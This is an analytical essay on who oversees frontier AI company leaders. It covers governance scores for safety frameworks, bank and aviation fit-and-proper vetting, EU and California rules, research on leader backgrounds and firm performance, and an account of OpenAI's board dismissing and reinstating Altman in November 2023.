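OpenAI earned its 90% for its Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's board approved changes to the company's framework and received reports on risk, but had no dedicated committee. Anthropic did much better on the last criterion because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Naver has the strongest arrangement, because its board or risk committee makes the final decision itself. But Naver did so badly on identifying and measuring risks that its directors might have little to base a decision on.

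Below the board, the chief executive usually makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues didn't score this discretion separately, but concluded that in most cases it "remains substantial", without enough challenge from directors. OpenAI's framework made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and let leadership decide without its internal safety advisory group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, made "the ultimate determination". Companies often qualified their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so a leader could decline to pause without clearly breaking most of them.

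Other checks that are routine in banks were mostly missing. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These gaps are harder to excuse than the low scores for measuring risk, because banks have long known how to run a risk committee, while nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model will escape human control. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

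The study assesses companies' written frameworks, and their conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety information its framework had promised. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though the study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score. The scores also date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version the study had assessed and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. When Amodei delayed a training run that November, he and his colleagues seem to have been relying more on their own discretion than on a commitment.

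### Vetting a bank's chief executive

None of these frameworks gives anyone outside the company a say in who leads it. By contrast, under Britain's senior managers regime, in force since 2016, a bank needs official approval before a new chief executive can start work.

The bank does its own checks before it applies. It looks for a criminal record, collects references covering the past six years, and writes a statement of what the candidate will be responsible for. Officials then apply the fit and proper test, judging whether the candidate is honest and has a good reputation, is competent to do this particular job, and has sound personal finances. They often interview candidates for the top posts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, makes the decision and needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

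If the regulators plan to refuse a candidate, they must first give their reasons and let the bank and the candidate respond. A candidate who is still refused can appeal to a tribunal, but can't do the job without approval. Formal refusals are rare because candidates who expect one usually withdraw.

Curvestone, a software vendor, summarises the regime as approved people in named posts, a written statement of what each person is responsible for, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, and enforceable rules of conduct. When something goes wrong, the regulator knows whose job it was to prevent it.

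The test can fail badly. In 2010, under an earlier and looser system, regulators approved Paul Flowers as chair of the Co-operative Bank. He was a Methodist minister who had worked in banking for only a few years as a young man, and by 2013 the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. In 2015 regulators approved Jes Staley to run Barclays under the same system. He was later fined for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the FCA banned him from senior posts over a letter that misled it about his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, nearly four years after he had left the bank. The senior managers regime, which began a few months after Staley's appointment, at least made it possible to hold him to account for specific acts.

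American aviation regulators check the competence of the managers closest to the danger. An airline that wants a certificate to operate must name its director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks that they qualify. A director of operations normally needs the highest grade of pilot's licence and three years' recent experience of managing similar flights, though the FAA can make exceptions. If the FAA turns someone down, the airline must propose another person. The FAA can also deny a certificate to a new airline if one of these managers helped cause another airline to lose its certificate. The chief executive isn't on the list, whereas British bank regulators also check whether the person at the top is honest.

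The honesty part of the British test would probably work well for AI companies. Under it, an official would have had to weigh Sutskever's memos about Altman against Altman's denials, and could have done so without 700 employees threatening to leave. The competence part would be harder to apply, since people disagree about what the head of an AI company needs to know. It might be easier to copy the FAA and require a qualified head of safety.

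No country appears to vet AI executives in this way, and the main proposals for regulating frontier AI don't call for it. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, proposes a process for checking models, not managers, based on how the FAA certifies new aircraft. A regulator would list the requirements a large model must meet before release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them.

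In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential decision at an AI company should have a named owner and a record, made beforehand, of who challenged it and what they said. An outside supervisor would read the full record and have the authority to stop the decision. If the owner overrode a warning, the record would name them. These measures would identify who made each decision, but they include no test of whether that person was fit to make it.

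British financial regulators asked whether a senior manager at each firm should be specifically responsible for AI, and most of the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. British lawmakers have been more willing to punish executives after a narrowly defined failure. In April 2026 they backed criminal liability for senior managers whose companies don't take down intimate images shared without consent, but rejected a proposal to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

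### Named responsibility in Europe and California

Some rules already cover how frontier AI companies operate internally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

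Under the safety chapter, companies should say who is responsible for severe risks at each level. A board committee or an independent body should oversee how the company manages them. The executives who run research or products should own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor those risks and must not run the business that produces them. Auditors should check that the system works. Large banks have a similar arrangement, and it would fill several of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found.

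California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance they use to make sure it is carried out, but they decide what that governance is. They must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and share those reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This may be the law's most useful feature, because directors can learn about dangers without going through the chief executive.

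Neither sets personal qualifications for a chief executive or other senior managers. SB 53 doesn't require a company to name a responsible individual. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every ten minutes in late 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

A fit and proper test would go much further than either, and recent history suggests it would be hard to pass in America. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared bills up to June 2026 and found that those that became law were modest and matched what companies already did.

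### Objections to stronger checks

Only a few decisions need a second signature, so checks would slow a company in a close race less than critics usually suggest. The rules can also make it easier to stop something than to start it. Before a rocket launch each station has to say "go", and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a single "no-go" is enough to hold the launch. In the same way, a chief executive could be allowed to shut down a dangerous model alone but need the board's consent to train a much larger one. Waiting months for a new leader to be approved could do real damage, and British regulators deal with this problem by letting a bank use an unapproved stand-in for up to 12 weeks.

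Amodei has given a more principled answer. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy or its right to govern itself to become more efficient or secure. He was arguing against letting AI govern people, but the same reasoning applies to chief executives.

Political control is a much better objection. A government that can veto a company's leader can use the veto to punish critics or reward friends. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The same administration called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Amodei refused its terms. If it had also had the power to decide whether he was a fit and proper person, it might well have ruled that he wasn't.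 Amodei is wary of sole government control and has suggested some form of joint governance (Bolt, 2026).

Supporters of vetting can reply that the British system has protections against this, including published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. These protections work best when the regulator is independent of the government. That independence is in doubt in the United States, since Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 without claiming the misconduct or neglect that the law required. Courts can help, but Anthropic waited months for rulings and then got two that conflicted.

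In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies. A company that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would examine the whole company, including its internal processes, instead of one model at a time. Under this scheme, no single official could block a leader. But companies might choose the most lenient certifier, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against, and a leader who disliked the scrutiny could stay out.

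For now, a government veto over who leads American AI companies looks more dangerous than helpful. The case for one is stronger in countries with more independent regulators, but few frontier companies are based there. A country that acts alone also risks losing access to the technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study of British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the UK market if Britain imposes requirements they don't already meet.

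There are also too few people qualified to do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that much of the framework OpenAI had proposed for federal law depended on institutions to assess companies, which did not yet exist. Governments will struggle to hire people whom AI companies would pay millions of dollars a year. This shortage is a serious obstacle to checking models, but it matters less for checking leaders, because bank regulators already know how to investigate whether someone is honest. There are also few leaders to investigate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier AI.

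The last objection is that companies will satisfy the rules on paper and carry on as before. There is already some evidence of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, yet OpenAI didn't report one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that unclear wording about what counts as an incident may be partly why.

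Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people should treat any power to stop a company as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or an independent observer has watched a test. They would ask each company who can stop a system, how long they have had that power, how many decisions have changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has ever tried the stop. They would rather hear an honest "not yet" than a description of a process. A board could easily run such a test by ordering a halt to a training run on a day that management didn't choose, and timing how long it took. Rehearsing the dismissal of a popular chief executive would be much harder, because no drill can reproduce how staff and investors will react to a real one.

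## Do leaders' backgrounds predict results? Evidence from other industries

Each view of who should run an AI company includes a prediction about how a certain kind of leader will perform, and the AI industry is too young to test these predictions. Hospitals, banks and large listed companies have had thousands of chief executives and directors, so researchers can compare doctors with managers, founders with successors, and famous leaders with obscure ones. But boards don't pick leaders at random, so when two groups of companies get different results, the cause may be the leaders or whatever made the companies choose them.

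### Hospitals run by doctors

The best-known evidence for expert leaders comes from American hospitals. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined whether the chief executives of top-ranked hospitals had trained as doctors. It covered the 100 highest-scoring hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) in the 2009 U.S. News & World Report rankings, counting a hospital once for each list it appeared on. Doctors held 122 of the 300 chief executive posts, or 41%, at a time when they ran fewer than 4% of all American hospitals.

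Hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than hospitals led by managers. In cancer care, for example, they averaged 31.6 points, against 23.6. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, which is large for one fact about a leader's training. It didn't depend on the number of beds, and the pattern held among hospitals that appeared in only one of the three lists. Still, the chief executive's training accounted for only 9% of the variation in cancer scores.

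The scores may not measure hospital quality accurately. They combine death rates with staffing, equipment and a hospital's reputation among doctors, and doctors may think more highly of a hospital run by another doctor.

### Did the doctors make the hospitals better?

Goodall warned that the best hospitals may be more likely to look for doctors to lead them, and that doctors may be more likely to want to run the best hospitals. The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to resemble the real ones, to illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose leaders have no effect on quality. Of 100 cancer hospitals, 20 are elite and score 50 points each, and the other 80 score 22 each. Doctors lead 16 of the elite hospitals (80%, close to the real rate among the 21 hospitals on the magazine's Honor Roll) and 35 of the others.

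The 51 hospitals led by doctors then average 30.8 points, and the 49 led by managers average 24.3. This 6.5-point gap is most of the difference Goodall found, even though the leaders did not cause any of it.

Researchers can try to compare only similar hospitals, but they can't adjust for what they haven't measured. A university hospital with a strong research tradition might attract the best surgeons and also prefer a doctor as its head, whatever its size. A better study would follow the same hospitals before and after they replaced a manager with a doctor, as Goodall recommended. Even that can mislead, because a board may hire a doctor as part of a plan that also includes more nurses and new equipment.

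Goodall replies that the best hospitals have the widest choice of candidates, so their choosing doctors is some evidence that doctors make good leaders. That is reasonable, but rich hospitals may also choose doctors for prestige.

Later research is mixed. Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2019), in *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?*, compared the largest American hospitals and again found higher quality ratings at those run by doctors, but no difference in profit margins. Their study has the same weakness of comparing different hospitals at one time. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, followed English public hospitals as their chief executives changed, and found little evidence that individual chief executives affected performance. English hospitals have less freedom than American ones,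 because the government sets many of their targets and much of their budget. But the finding raises the possibility that the leader matters less than either side assumes.

### Hiring from outside

Companies that depend on research offer a closer comparison with AI. *Outside CEOs and innovation* (Cummings and Knott, 2018) found that companies' "research quotient" declined under chief executives hired from outside, compared with those promoted from within. The research quotient is roughly the percentage by which a company's revenue rises when it spends 1% more on research and development. Cummings and Knott wanted to explain why the productivity of American companies' research had fallen by 65% while the share of chief executives hired from outside had doubled.

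The idea for the study came from interviews with chief technology officers, who described new chief executives beginning to treat research as an expense instead of an investment. A chief executive who doesn't understand the technology has to rely on standard financial measures, which make a speculative project look like a waste of money. Cutting such projects raises profits for a while and often lifts the stock price. Olivier Chatain, an editor at the journal that published the study, noted that the damage showed up five years after a chief executive's appointment.

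The drop was larger at companies that did a lot of research and under leaders from more distant industries. It was smaller under leaders from a very similar industry or from a company that was good at research. This supports the idea that expertise is what matters, but only indirectly, because the study infers leaders' expertise from where they had worked.

Selection is a problem here too, since companies often turn to outsiders when they are in trouble. Chatain says that Cummings and Knott ruled out weak research as the reason for the hiring. It is harder to rule out every other kind of trouble. A shrinking market, for example, could both prompt a board to hire an outsider and make research less profitable. Cummings and Knott advise boards to consider candidates' technical knowledge, but they don't tell them to avoid outsiders.

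Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues (2019), in *CEO selection as risk-taking*, found that outsiders' results tend to be more extreme than insiders', whether good or bad. So a study of averages can miss how much risk a board takes when it chooses a CEO. A struggling retailer might reasonably hire an outsider, because its shareholders can't lose much more. A board mainly worried about the worst case would want the person with the narrower range of outcomes, even if the averages were the same.

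### What happens after the awards

A company that relies on its leader's fame should worry about how fame affects leaders. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied American chief executives who won prestigious awards, mostly from business magazines. Luck makes the effect of winning hard to isolate, because people win awards after unusually good years, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without an award.

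To deal with this, they estimated each chief executive's chance of winning from facts such as the company's size and recent returns. They then compared the winners with people who had seemed about as likely to win but hadn't. Over the next three years, shares in the winners' companies did 15% to 26% worse. The winners were also paid more, wrote more books and took more seats on other companies' boards, and their companies were more likely to adjust their accounts to make earnings look better. These effects were strongest at companies where shareholders had little power over management, which suggests that a stronger board can limit the damage.

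The comparison's reliability depends on the facts used to make it. If magazines tend to choose people whose companies are about to stop growing, for reasons that don't show up in past returns, the later decline would look like an effect of the award even though it would have happened anyway.

However, *Which Skills Matter in the Market for CEOs?* (Falato, Li and Milbourn, 2015) found that boards paid more for new chief executives with better press coverage, faster careers and degrees from more selective colleges, and that companies led by such people later did better. A good reputation may therefore be a useful sign when a board is hiring, even though sudden fame may be bad for a sitting chief executive.

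### Founders who stay

Founders have a good record at listed companies. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Fahlenbrach (2009) studied the largest American public companies, 11% of which still had a founder as chief executive. Equal investments in each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a comparable benchmark by 8.3% a year. The advantage was 4.4% a year after adjusting for industry and other company and leader characteristics. Founders also spent more on research and equipment.

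But the sample excludes founders whose companies failed, or whose investors forced them out before the company went public. The period also includes the technology boom of the late 1990s.

In *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance* (2009), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tried to correct for selection by using the number of founders a company had and the proportion of them who had died. Both affect whether a founder is still in charge but should have little effect on the company's current performance. They still found that founder-CEOs improved performance. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, although the number of founders could affect performance in other ways.

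In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) found a different pattern in young companies. Among more than 6,000 American start-ups, those whose founders kept control were worth less. Each further step of control, such as remaining chief executive or also controlling the board, was associated with a 17% to 22% lower valuation. This may be because founders who refuse to give up control find it harder to attract money and good managers. But it may also be because investors don't care enough to demand control of weak start-ups, or because founders of very promising ones have to give up more control to pay for rapid growth.

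Special voting rights seem to reduce the benefit of having a founder in charge. Villalonga and Amit (2006), in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, studied Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2000. Founders added value when they served as chief executive, or as chair with a hired chief executive. The gain was smaller where shares had unequal votes or shareholders had agreed to vote together. Companies run by the founder's descendants were worth less than they would otherwise have been.

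### Financial experts in the financial crisis

After the 2008 crisis, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks were doing. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, tested this on American banks and similar institutions with more than $1 billion in assets. Their sample covered 2003 to 2008 and included up to 322 institutions. They counted an independent director as a financial expert if he or she worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. About a quarter of the institutions had no such director. At JPMorgan Chase, two of the 12 independent directors qualified.

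Banks with more experts on their boards did worse in the crisis. Share prices in the sample fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008, and one standard deviation more board expertise was associated with a further fall of 5%. Before the crisis, the banks with more expertise had more volatile share prices, and the large ones among them held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, for their size. Banks with more independent boards had lower risk.

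Expert directors may not avoid a danger they understand, because a bank's shareholders can profit from a bet that loses money on average. Imagine a bank with $95 from depositors and $5 from shareholders, and a bet that has an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $15. On average the bet loses $2.50. But the shareholders can lose only their $5, because government insurance repays the depositors, so on average the bet makes them $2.50. A director who is loyal to shareholders may therefore be more likely to vote for the bet if they understand how the losses are split.

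Minton and colleagues also suggested that experts were more comfortable with complicated products because they knew them well. They left it to others to find out which explanation was right. The answer matters to anyone choosing directors, because changing whom the experts serve would help if the first explanation is right, but it wouldn't make an overconfident expert more careful.

The link between expertise and share prices disappeared in the full sample when the researchers also adjusted for things like a bank's property loans, though it remained among large banks. Banks that already wanted to take risks may have recruited financial experts to help them. The researchers looked for signs that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans and found none, but they still advised caution about cause and effect. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the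 Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), reached much the same conclusions and found only a weak link between expertise and better performance before the crisis.

Fernandes and Fich (2009) got very different results when they measured expertise by directors' average years of experience in banking. Minton and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies measured expertise, which banks they included and what adjustments they made. Another possible explanation is that people who have worked in banks for decades, and remember earlier crises, behave differently from people with general knowledge of finance.

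Studies in other countries mostly agree that banks with more financial expertise on their boards take more risk. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that more financial expertise on the boards of 200 German cooperative banks went with more risk and no better performance, and suggested overconfidence as the reason. Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, also found more risk at British banks, especially large ones, but better performance too. One would expect both results if the experts were good at taking risks that usually pay off.

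### Someone whose job is to say no

Knowledge seems to have helped banks more when the people who had it were responsible for controlling risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of America's 100 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They used years of company filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk department was. The index covered whether a bank had an officer in charge of company-wide risk, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

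They were most interested in tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured it each year by averaging the losses on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days. Banks whose risk departments were strong before the crisis had smaller losses on such days in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. An early draft of the study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), also found that these banks had bought fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

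Directors' experience seems to have been a poor substitute for a strong risk department. Risk departments tended to be weaker where more of the independent directors had worked in finance, perhaps because those boards thought they could judge the risks themselves. Together with the Minton study, this suggests that a company can have plenty of expertise at the top and still lack anyone with the rank and independence to restrain it.

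A cautious culture may have given some banks both strong risk departments and safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. A bank's tail risk was lower in years after its controls were stronger, which a permanently cautious culture can't explain. But a bank that had just had a scare might have tightened its controls and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that such scares didn't fully explain the result, but they conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

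The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the crisis, allowed a better test. It required listed American banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to appoint a chief risk officer. Some banks already had them. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues compared those banks with the ones the law forced to change. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk fell significantly in 3%, about what chance alone would produce, and rose significantly in 14%. The rest showed no clear effect.

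Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that a law forcing banks to set up these committees didn't reduce risk. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially if its members were knowledgeable about risk. In interviews, the researchers learned that committees do challenge management, but that tasks required by regulators get in the way. Economists haven't settled the matter. At least one other analysis of the same law concluded that the new committees did make banks safer. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks under stricter supervision, likewise found that banks whose boards formally set how much risk they would accept had lower tail risk and performed better.

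Because the committees were voluntary, the selection problem arises again. A bank that wants to be careful will choose to have a committee, and would probably have been careful without one. If so, Ellul and Yerramilli were partly measuring how much banks cared about risk. Their evidence still supports internal checks more strongly than the Minton study supports expert directors, but a chief risk officer whom nobody in the company wanted probably won't achieve much.

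### Applying this to AI companies

Nobody could repeat these studies on frontier AI companies. Four of the ten best-known developers are led by people who first became known as AI researchers. If a research background improved results by two-thirds of a standard deviation, as much as medical training appeared to at the hospitals, a standard statistical test comparing those four companies with the other six would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a good result. They can compare hospitals by counting deaths among similar patients, but there is no accepted measure of how safely a company develops AI.

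Goodall's finding applies to AI companies best as support for the argument that staff trust a leader who has done their job. It helps little in choosing between kinds of technical expert, because medical training, unlike a career in AI research, always covers how to avoid doing harm. The work on outside chief executives has the same limitation. Another problem with applying it is that a leader who gets more out of each dollar of research will build powerful AI sooner, which a shareholder would welcome but a person worried about safety might not.

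That work is a reasonable warning against hiring a manager from a distant industry. But it is weak evidence against hiring an outsider with closely related experience, like Suleyman, because such leaders did the least harm to research.

The evidence on fame only partly applies to Altman. By his own account he had no shares in OpenAI, so the finding about pay doesn't fit him well. Time spent away from the company is harder to judge, because persuading investors and governments is part of an AI leader's job, unlike writing a memoir. The link with weak oversight is more worrying, since several AI companies give outside shareholders little power over the person in charge.

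Founders or co-founders lead eight of the ten companies, so there are almost no other leaders to compare them with. Fahlenbrach's results are about returns to shareholders, so they are little evidence of whether founders take fewer risks with other people's safety, and AI founders might earn those returns by racing competitors. The finding about unequal voting rights is relevant to Meta and Anthropic, but it also concerns value to shareholders. Anthropic's founders say they need their votes to protect the mission, and the company could succeed at that mission even if its shares did badly.

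The bank board study probably applies best to AI companies, because they have a similar incentive problem. Their investors can lose only what they put in, while the public would suffer most of the harm if a model caused a disaster. A director who was a technical expert but served only the investors might understand this and still vote to release the model. Directors of a public benefit corporation can put safety ahead of profit, and the experts on OpenAI's safety committee sit on the board of a non-profit. This may make expertise more useful than it was at the banks, provided the directors don't have large personal stakes in the company's success.

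Every AI leader's record so far calls for caution, because the harm from taking too much risk can take years to appear. Someone ranking bank boards at the end of 2006 might have concluded that financial experts were good for a bank, because shares in the banks that had them on the board had done a little better. The losses came in the next two years. An AI company that takes too much risk could also look well run for years, with the best models and the fastest growth, until something goes badly wrong.

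Banks had earlier crises to learn from, but Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk departments than other banks over the following decade, and did no more than the others to strengthen them. So a company may not learn much even from a bad experience, and the worst AI failures may have no precedent. Near misses such as the break-ins of 2026 are the closest substitute. A board that wanted to copy the better banks would strengthen its risk department while the company was still doing well.

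## Can a board dismiss its chief executive? OpenAI in November 2023

A risk committee can't do much about a chief executive who ignores it unless the board can dismiss them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and took him back five days later. For nearly two years, outsiders had to piece together what had gone wrong from leaks and short official statements. Then most of the people involved had to answer questions under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

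### Four votes out of six

At the start of 2023, nine people sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the rest of the organisation. Three left that year, leaving Altman, Brockman (the chair), Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The six couldn't agree on replacements. They had been feuding for more than a year, partly over the empty seats, according to New York Times reporting that Willison summarised in *22nd November 2023* (2023).

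OpenAI had filed its bylaws with California's charity regulator in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The bylaws let the board remove any officer "with or without cause", and if all six directors voted, four votes were enough. Calling a meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, which would have warned Altman, but the directors could also act in writing without a meeting. Four of them could sign a document removing the other two from the board. The four would then be the whole board, and could dismiss the chief executive if they all signed a second document.

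These rules date from January 2016, and OpenAI must have amended them at least once since, because they allowed only seven directors. But the board's actions were consistent with them. On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document ending Altman's employment, as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). They also removed Brockman from the board.

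Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, recorded in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo based largely on screenshots from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He also wrote a memo about Brockman, which may be why The New Yorker counted about 70 pages. He didn't send the 52-page memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

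A majority could easily have formed against Toner instead of Altman. In October, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported it. Under the 2016 rules, four votes could remove a director too, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed only one more vote to remove her. Within weeks, Sutskever was voting with Toner against Altman. This may help explain why the four moved so fast once they agreed.

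### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Altman he was dismissed on a video call on Friday, November 17, and announced it soon afterwards. Their statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. The statement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman could have stayed on as president, but he quit the same day. Three senior researchers followed him, including Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist.

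On Saturday Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Meanwhile, according to McCauley's testimony, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

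By then Altman and the board were discussing his return. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (2023) that the talks had stalled over his role and the makeup of the board. On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision. That night they named Emmett Shear, the co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive in place of Murati, who had reportedly sided with Altman. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI board names Emmett Shear interim CEO as Altman reinstatement attempt fails*.

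On Monday, OpenAI employees signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. More than 500 of the 700-plus employees had signed it by the time Axios published *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023). Within days more than 750 had signed, by Field's count, which was nearly everyone. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. He said in his deposition that he had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way".

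The board still had the legal power to keep Shear and refuse to negotiate. With Altman and Brockman gone it had four members, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were a majority even without Sutskever. But late on Tuesday the two sides announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, though neither would rejoin the board for now. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman accepted an independent investigation into what had happened. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer on the board.

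Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning to OpenAI, which included replacing the original board and having Nadella approve the new one, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. GeekWire reported that messages disclosed in the trial showed Microsoft executives discussing "board considerations". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, therefore seems to have had a say in choosing the board that would oversee its chief executive.

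### Choosing a successor in a weekend

Most leaders of frontier AI companies founded them, so there are few records of a board looking for a new leader. OpenAI's directors approached at least five people in three days.

The directors first chose Murati as interim chief executive. In their announcement, they called her "exceptionally qualified" because she already led research, product and safety. She had also supplied much of the case against Altman. But the directors don't seem to have made sure that she would defend their decision. According to Toner, Murati wouldn't stay on unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, and didn't realise that her own support would decide it.

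Murati, by contrast, said that the board had followed a process nobody could trust and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). On Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive that evening and that it wouldn't be her. She described the new chief executive as a "rando twitch guy".

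Before appointing Shear, the directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman. The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* reported that they raised a merger with Anthropic to help persuade him, but that he quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that he declined both the job and the merger.

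Sutskever described Anthropic as more eager in his deposition. He recalled a board call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which they would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said they were excited about it but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. He didn't know what the obstacles were, or whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. Drew noted in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that such a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left in 2020.

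Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused to leave Anthropic but was willing to talk about combining it with OpenAI. The press reports came out within days but relied on anonymous sources. Sutskever testified under oath, but about a phone call from two years earlier.

There is only thin evidence that the board dismissed Altman to help Anthropic, though the merger talks made that an obvious criticism. Sutskever, who wrote the memo against Altman, was "very unhappy" about the merger. He recalled that no other director opposed it and that Toner was the most supportive. OpenAI's lawyer also asked him about Toner's article and her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Daniela Amodei's husband.

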